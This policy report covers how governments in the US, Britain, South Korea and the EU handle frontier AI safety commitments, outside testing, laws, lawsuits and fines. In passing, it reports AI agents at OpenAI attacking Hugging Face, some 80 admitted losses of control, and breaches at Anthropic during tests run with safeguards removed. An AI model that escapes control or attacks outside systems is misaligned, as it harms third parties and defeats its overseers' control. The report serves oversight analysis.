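| AI that automates research | An argument that risks are acceptable, due once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | No commitment to produce one; a higher threshold |
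| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

The old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic had also always been able to revise the policy. A personal post on the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that people could easily think the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

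Anthropic revised its promise openly and gave its reasons, which is different from breaking it. A company breaks a promise when it acts against the version in force at the time, or when it rewrites the promise to fit what it has already done. Either supports enforcement where the law requires a developer to follow its own safety policy, as California's SB 53 does. An open revision made in advance gives an enforcer little basis for action, and punishing it would discourage other companies from putting ambitious commitments in writing.

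A company that openly revises its safety commitments can still leave the public with less protection. Less than nine months after dropping its implied commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research. There is no evidence that it made the change to prepare for this announcement, and Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused. But if a careful developer decides that promising a safeguard alone would put it at too great a disadvantage, a government that considers the safeguard necessary has a good reason to require it of everyone. Officials can judge a revision by asking whether the company announced it before acting on it, explained what it was giving up, and stood to benefit immediately.

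Misleading reports are more serious because they affect how officials interpret every other signal. METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR did not accuse Anthropic of deceit in either case. A regulator should first require a company with weak reasoning to redo its analysis, and should reserve penalties for false statements or for errors repeated after a reviewer has pointed them out.

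### Outside testing on the company's terms

Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed outside scrutiny in 2026 but set limits on it. Anthropic gave METR extensive data and then redacted most of what mattered. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

According to METR's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the summary notes. But OpenAI restricted the investigation almost entirely to the week of 7 to 13 July, and the investigators spent only six days on site. Greenblatt explains that they could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, or whether OpenAI's response was adequate.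 The investigation period also excluded the warnings in May and June, which would matter most to an enforcer.

A company's agreement to a narrow outside investigation is harder to judge than an outright refusal, because the company can truthfully say that independent experts have investigated. METR reduces this problem by publishing what it could not examine and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It still depends on companies for access, and has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises their redactions.

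Refusing a test can justify a penalty only if the company had a duty to allow it. Refusing a voluntary test can still justify creating such a duty, especially if several companies keep investigators from examining the same questions. The duty could be limited to giving inspectors the right, after a serious incident, to choose which period and questions to examine, while allowing the company to argue that certain details should stay secret.

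### When careful companies cannot hold out alone

In 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, justified changing its own policy with the old argument that competition weakens voluntary safety. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely. The company therefore weakened its promise in response to pressure it expected. It later used similar reasoning to declare its research threshold met, based on abilities it expected.

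Officials need to test such a claim, because any company can blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway, and a market leader may ask for rules that smaller firms would find harder to meet. They can check whether the company would accept the safeguard if everyone had to. Anthropic commits to certain industry-wide measures if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. Williams and Freund nevertheless thought that it was doing less to promote regulation than its own argument implied it should.

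Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI suspended part of its training after the Hugging Face breach and delayed a release, although no law required it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, but on 30 November the company delayed training its next model. Developers can apparently slow down for some weeks, but we can infer little from these cases about whether they could do so for a year, or keep up a safeguard that makes every product slower or less useful.

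Stronger evidence would be a pattern in which one company weakens a safeguard and others follow, or in which companies that spend more on safety steadily lose customers or staff. Williams and Freund worried in March that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A regulator could check for this by comparing successive versions of every company's policy, which are mostly public. Customer and staffing data are private, so the regulator would have to demand them. Either pattern takes time to establish, and the careful companies may already have become less careful by the time a government has proof. Evidence of either pattern would support only a duty that applies to the whole industry.

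### Combining signals

No single signal is very reliable, so officials need a way to combine signals. Suppose officials believe there is a 5 per cent chance that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. A signal appears at 70 per cent of developers with inadequate safeguards (the hit rate) and at 10 per cent of those with adequate ones (the false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 developers, 50 have inadequate safeguards, and 35 of these show the signal, as do 95 of the other 950. If a developer shows the signal, the chance that its safeguards are inadequate is therefore 35 out of 130, or about 27 per cent.

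Now add a second signal with the same error rates. If it is independent of the first, it appears at 70 per cent of the 35 developers with inadequate safeguards, or 24.5 of them, and at 10 per cent of the 95 others, or 9.5. The chance that safeguards are inadequate rises to 24.5 out of 34, or about 72 per cent. The same calculation in terms of odds is

1/19 × 7 × 7 = 49/19,

because the starting odds are 1 to 19 and each signal is seven times as likely when safeguards are inadequate.

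Multiplying by 7 twice is correct only if the second signal brings new information. Two analysts who use the same faulty data will make the same mistake. The table shows the results when the second signal sometimes repeats the first and is otherwise independent.

| How often the second signal repeats the first | Chance that safeguards are inadequate after both |
|---|---|
| Never | 72% |
| One time in five | 50% |
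| Half the time | 36% |
| Always | 27% |

Even a little repetition between the signals matters a lot because it mostly adds false alarms. If the signals are independent, the second confirms 10 per cent of the first's false alarms. If the second repeats the first one time in five, it confirms 28 per cent of them. A measure worthwhile only above a 40 per cent probability would pass the test with independent signals, but fail if the second repeated the first half the time.

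METR's estimate and Anthropic's declaration about AI research in November 2026 were not fully independent signals, because both drew heavily on Anthropic's internal data. METR's staff examined the data critically, which added something, though much less than a separate set of measurements would have. News coverage added no further evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding, so officials who treated it as further confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

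The summer's incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic looked for breaches because OpenAI had disclosed one, so the two announcements were not independent. The breaches happened separately and had different immediate causes, but both occurred partly because the companies tested hacking ability with reduced safeguards and too little monitoring. Together they are strong evidence that such tests need better containment. They are much weaker evidence about the safeguards on the companies' public products, because neither company was using those safeguards in these tests.

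How hard a company searches also affects what its reports mean. A thorough review might raise the hit rate to 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 30 per cent, since even a developer with good safeguards will find minor failures if it looks closely. A report would then raise the probability only from 5 to about 14 per cent. An official who used the original error rates would be too harsh on the companies that searched most carefully.

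The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the first signal appears and an independent second one does not, the probability falls from 27 to about 11 per cent. An official who watches ten independent signals, each with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one at a developer whose safeguards are adequate. Someone who wants to escalate can nearly always find a reason, so a regulator should decide in advance which signals to watch, and it should record those that do not appear.

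Nobody has measured the hit rates or false-alarm rates of signals for frontier AI, and with so few companies, estimates may never be precise. Officials can still check whether two signals come from different data, people and causes. If they already have a company's forecast, for example, they will usually learn more from an unannounced inspection than from a second analysis of the same benchmark scores.

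## Turning guidance into law: choices made in the United States, Britain and South Korea

Since 2024, legislators in the United States, Britain and South Korea have had to decide whether to turn advice and voluntary commitments on frontier AI into binding duties. None tied the decision to a measurable trigger. The American state laws that passed mainly require companies to publish their own safety practices and follow them. Bills that would let a government stop a dangerous model have failed or not yet come to a vote.

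### California's veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. An early draft, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), would also have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to receive incident reports, but legislators replaced it with a smaller board before the final vote.

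If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later breaches. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

Supporters of the bill, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted developers to take precautions before a catastrophe instead of paying for the damage afterwards. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set safety rules for frontier models. Developers who publish their models' weights also feared liability for how other people used them.

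Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

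The release of o1-mini that same month gave his first objection some support. His second objection is weaker for the harms the bill addressed, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever most customers use it for.

### SB 53 makes a company's own rules enforceable

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned the expert report on frontier AI policy that appeared in June 2025. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and it protects employees who report dangers.

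The law's most important clause requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A developer that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an official analysis for the California Legislature. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its implied commitment to pause without breaking this clause, as long as it explained the change.

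Legislators weakened the bill late in its passage. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Assessments of models that a company uses only internally became confidential. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody.

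CSIS reports that in July 2025 legislators also added a requirement for developers to hire an outside evaluator, but removed it from the final text, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used one.

Newsom presented the law as a way to build public trust. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that he also presented it as a blueprint for other states. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Much of the industry wanted a single federal rule instead, while people who preferred SB 1047 can object that the penalty is too small. The law's heavier duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The fine won't deter a company that expects to gain more than that by breaking its framework, so something else would have to, such as bad publicity or a private lawsuit.

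### New York copies California and adds a supervisor

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

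Most of the changes brought New York into line with California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the rewrite defined large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computing power, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. A compulsory outside audit, which had already met fierce opposition, was also dropped.

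| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional | Optional |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Start date | January 2025, with audits from 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

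New York's law still goes further than California's in a few respects. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists additions on incident response, disclosure of who owns a developer, penalties and oversight. The most important is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. Hochul complained that the original duties were too vague, and the office can make them more specific as officials learn, without going back to the legislature each time. If it also specifies what a company's framework must contain, companies could find it harder to meet their obligations with easy promises.

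Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation, a duty that California and New York dropped. By October 2026, three states had enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The federal government has tried to discourage these laws. On 11 December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that he wanted to avoid 50 discordant sets of rules. The order also raised the prospect of withholding federal money from states with onerous AI laws. Companies bear a cost if each state defines an incident differently, but New York reduced that cost without a federal law by copying California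 when it rewrote its act.

### Washington: promises with deadlines, and three bills

The White House has mostly preferred voluntary commitments, even when a new AI ability alarmed it. CSIS recounts that after Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, officials considered an order requiring companies to prove new models safe before release. The order they issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for early government access. On 12 June, however, the government used an export control directive to block non-U.S. citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The administration was therefore willing to use coercion under an existing law but declined to create a new duty.

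In September six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a four-point accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Officials described it as "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The news site Semafor called it "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The dates will make a missed promise easy to see, but a company that misses one faces no penalty under the accord.

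Congress has been busier but has passed nothing. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill they introduced on 23 July covered audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road"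 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Two stronger bills followed by early December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

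| | Who would test models | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government decision to block the model; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval, which every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | Failure to meet government standards, or a decision by the commerce secretary to block it |

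If an overworked regulator never reached a decision, the MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market, which would hurt the company and its customers. The FRONTIER Act would let the model through, and the public would bear the risk. The MONITOR Act's licence is therefore better at stopping dangerous models, while the FRONTIER Act's blocking power is better at avoiding needless delays to safe ones. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two because it would require testing before any use of a model, including use inside the company. All three would apply before any breach, whereas California's and New York's penalties apply only after one.

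The SAFE AI Act is also the only one to deal directly with AI that speeds up AI research. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to mean it could ban fully automated AI research.

The bill's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, in those 18 months the company would make as much progress as it used to make in three years. The emergency power partly makes up for this delay, since it can cover the most dangerous cases while officials write the standards.

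Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that Congress had already let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and had failed. He also pointed out that the biggest AI companies were asking for regulation. They were, but companies do not all want the same regulation. In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. When a company blames competition for its weaker promises, the legislation it proposes to lawmakers is a fair test of its sincerity.

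As of early December, none of these bills was law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the others have none. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the president opposes regulation and can veto what they pass.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Conservative government said in 2024 that it would legislate once its understanding of the risks had matured. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election instead promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, the new government said it would seek suitable legislation, but the speech did not list an AI bill.

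In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the planned law would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. It would also turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent statutory body. Ministers did not publish penalties or a start date. They postponed the bill in early 2025, reportedly in part to align with the new American administration, and had not published a draft by the end of that year.

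Supporters of the bill argued that the institute's access to models should not depend on companies' consent. Hesitant ministers worried about driving away investment and about adopting rules that the United States, home to most of the developers, rejected. The second worry is partly justified, because a British duty to submit models for testing would be hard to use against a company that could delay its British launch. But waiting for the United States makes the timing of British law depend on American politics. A promise to legislate without a deadline, a draft or a penalty for failing to deliver has much the same weakness as a company's voluntary commitment.

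### South Korea's law and its year without fines

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 and set it to take effect on 22 January 2026. The act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or with AI used in high-impact decisions. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and monitor for safety incidents.

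The maximum fine is low, at 30 million won (about $20,000). It applies to a company that fails to notify users, to a large foreign company that does not appoint a representative in South Korea, and to any company that ignores an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a breach. A developer that neglects its risk assessment would therefore normally get an order first and pay a fine only if it disobeyed.

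The ministry then announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before late January 2027. It said this would give companies time to prepare, and it set up a help desk for them. Start-ups had complained that they did not know whether the act covered them. Civic groups thought the act already did too little for people harmed by AI, and saw the delay as a further concession. A ministry can end this kind of delay as easily as it began it, while changing a start date set in statute requires the legislature to act.

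Suspending a $20,000 fine gives up very little, since no frontier developer would change its plans over that amount. The ministry also said it would limit investigations in this period to exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. This gives up more, because a new regulator knows least about companies in its first year and could have inspected them to learn without punishing anyone.

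### California takes OpenAI to court

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is a way to coerce a developer without relying on a frontier AI statute. State officials opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Attorney General argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their protections deliberately removed, in a flawed environment.

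OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesman said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. A problem shared by other companies would be a good argument for a general duty, but it is a poor defence to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said and knew.

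The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has admitted, the maximum would be about $200,000. If it counted every misleading message that reached a customer, the maximum could be far higher. In a case over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual brochures and sales messages, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

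Some of a court's powers are stronger than those of many regulators. It can make OpenAI hand over internal documents, question its managers under oath and punish disobedience as contempt. It can also issue a temporary order within weeks if the state shows an urgent danger, and appoint an expert to check that the company complies. But judges can decide only the cases brought to them. A court cannot inspect a rival developer on its own initiative, write a testing standard for the industry or update an order every time models improve. It is also more likely to act on past harm than on predicted harm.

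Public nuisance cases can also be very slow. A group of Californian local governments brought one against makers of lead paint in 2000. They won at trial 13 years later, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. If the OpenAI case took as long, a final judgment would concern models that nobody had used for years, so the early stages matter most, including any temporary order or settlement.

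A settlement could be the outcome of the case closest to regulation, because OpenAI might accept outside monitoring that no statute requires. In October eight other states filed coordinated suits against the company over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that a large settlement with Meta in August may have encouraged those states. But lawyers negotiate settlements in private, and a settlement would not bind OpenAI's competitors, who would learn only what a similar lapse might cost them.

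### What prompted each step

| Step | Main prompt |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Dangerous abilities that legislators expected |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A fixed date for the start, but not for the first fines |
| Britain's proposed bill | An election promise with no date |
| American export order on Mythos and Fable | An ability already observed |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | The summer's incidents, and fear of automated AI research |
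| California's suit against OpenAI | An incident, and an allegedly broken promise |

The FRONTIER Act is hard to place in the table because its sponsors had published a draft before anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face. The attack does seem to have revived the idea of a power to shut a model down, which had disappeared from the newer state bills after SB 1047. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, as Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced. Senators working on a separate bill in September were reacting largely to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms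 and beyond*.

No disaster prompted any of these steps. Legislators had approved all the state laws, and South Korea's, before the summer of 2026, based on what they expected models to do. Because sponsors had no actual harm to cite, they had to bargain, and in California and New York they gave up audits and most of the penalties to get a law passed. After the incidents, federal proposals became much tougher within six months, moving from a draft that would have overridden state laws to bills that would let officials block a release. The midterm elections fell in the same period, so the incidents may not be the only cause.

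## Enforcing against a company: the European Union's steps from information request to fine

The European Union made its duties on frontier AI binding before South Korea or any American state did, so it is the first to have to decide how to enforce a law written for these models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties through its AI Office. By early December 2026 it had only requested information, though it could also take a model off the market.

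### A year of duties without powers

Since 2 August 2025, every developer of a general-purpose model has had to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that may pose systemic risk must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

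For the first year, the Commission could do little to a company that ignored these duties. The act's timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, started the duties early but delayed Article 101, which lets the Commission fine these developers. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* points out that the investigative powers did not start early either. The Commission therefore could not force a company to hand over documents until 2 August 2026.

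The AI Office relied on cooperation instead. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission asked developers to work informally with the office's technical staff and promised them help with compliance, especially if they had signed the voluntary code of practice. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes that year's supervision as very cooperative. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

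Unlike South Korea's year without fines, the EU's had an end date fixed in law, but it ended slightly too late for the summer's incidents. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face 12 days before the Commission's powers began, and Anthropic disclosed its three breaches three days before. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that senior Commission officials said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The Commission could not yet require developers to prove that they had such tools.

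A company could also argue in court that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that took place before the power to fine existed. This argument would be much weaker for a failing that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected.

### What each step requires

Only the Commission can enforce these duties. National authorities may ask it to use its powers, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, but they cannot bring a case themselves. The table lists the Commission's main options.

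| Step | Main condition | Must another step come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alert (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | No |
| Information request (Article 91) | The information is needed to assess compliance | No |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office has consulted the board of member states | Only if the purpose is to check compliance; the information already gathered must then be insufficient |
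| Measures to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | Serious and substantiated concern about the risk | Yes, an evaluation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | The article names none |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke a duty intentionally or negligently | Yes, preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts issues the alerts. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to give reasons and describe the facts, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* adds that a simple majority of members must approve each alert. An alert permits the Commission to act, but the Commission can ignore it without explaining why, so an alert is weaker than a trigger that forces a published decision.

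The European Commission's *Article 91* requires an information request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false answer. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible if they leave something out. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

If the company's answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, even if the office has not asked the company for information. The most obvious reason to start such an evaluation is an alert from experts.

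Under *Article 93*, the European Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for asking the developer to withdraw the model altogether. A court would probably still expect strong evidence that withdrawal was necessary, but that evidence could come from another source, such as the company's own incident report.

A developer of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the company a say in the outcome, which Kenneth Hayne disliked in the Australian regulator's settlements. But once binding, the commitments are enforceable, unlike those companies made in Seoul.

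The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking one of the act's duties, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same for all four, so a company cannot lower it by refusing to answer. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

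The Commission can therefore skip most of the steps. If a company's own report showed a clear breach, the Commission could send preliminary findings without an alert, an information request or an evaluation. In practice it may move more gradually than the law requires. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a first information request gets a second one before it risks a fine, although Article 101 does not mention a second request.

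### The procedural rules of July 2026

The European Commission adopted its detailed enforcement procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* on 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

For an evaluation under the regulation, the Commission can demand a model's source code and weights, access to the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during testing. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for a developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. The Commission sets the terms of the evaluation, whereas OpenAI largely decided which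 week METR and Redwood Research could examine when they investigated its agents.

Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This guards against conflicts of interest, but people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working with the companies that build them. If the Commission applied the rule very strictly, it could exclude some of the best evaluators.

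A company that receives preliminary findings gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest under confidentiality terms. The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. Its main time limit is on fines, which it must impose within five years of the conduct. Each information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

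The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the measures it requested did not work, if the company broke its binding commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The last ground suits AI because a model that seemed safe as a chatbot may become more dangerous once people use it to run agents.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

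This power comes close to the kind of emergency order that frontier AI needs, but it has two weaknesses. First, it requires a breach as well as a danger. If a developer complied with the act and its new model still proved alarming, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead. Second, the regulation does not say when interim measures expire, so an order based on a first look at the evidence could last for months unless the Commission sets an end date or a court intervenes.

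A company might also challenge the Commission's power to ban a model. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and the company could argue that a ban is much more than a procedural arrangement. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. This dispute would be awkward in an emergency, so the Commission would be wise to prepare for it beforehand.

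### Would the largest fine deter?

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher.

| Annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million | 3% |

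The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. Above it, the maximum is always 3 per cent of turnover, or about 11 days of sales.

A fine of €900 million is far more than California's $1 million per violation, but it may still be less than a developer could gain from a breach. Suppose a company with a turnover of €30 billion could make an extra €400 million by skipping safety tests and releasing a model a month earlier. The maximum fine would deter the company only if it thought the chance of paying was above 44 per cent. If it expected a fine of €300 million, a third of the maximum, the breach would be profitable even if the Commission was certain to punish it.

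The formula also favours fast-growing companies. If turnover rose from €10 billion last year to €30 billion this year, the maximum fine would be €300 million, or 1 per cent of current sales. A laboratory that had raised €5 billion from investors but sold nothing yet could be fined at most €15 million, or 0.3 per cent of its funds. That would hardly affect its plans, even if it were building a very capable model.

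Losing access to the European market could cost a company more than a fine. If a quarter of the €30 billion came from Europe, each month off the market would cost €625 million in sales, so about six weeks would cost as much as the largest fine. Companies may doubt that the Commission would withdraw a model already in wide use, but the threat of a delayed launch probably deters the biggest developers more than the threat of a fine.

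### OpenAI and Anthropic: the questions so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that week that the office had sent them to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how these companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

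The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. In the copyright cases, at least, the Commission tried persuasion first and made a formal demand when that failed.

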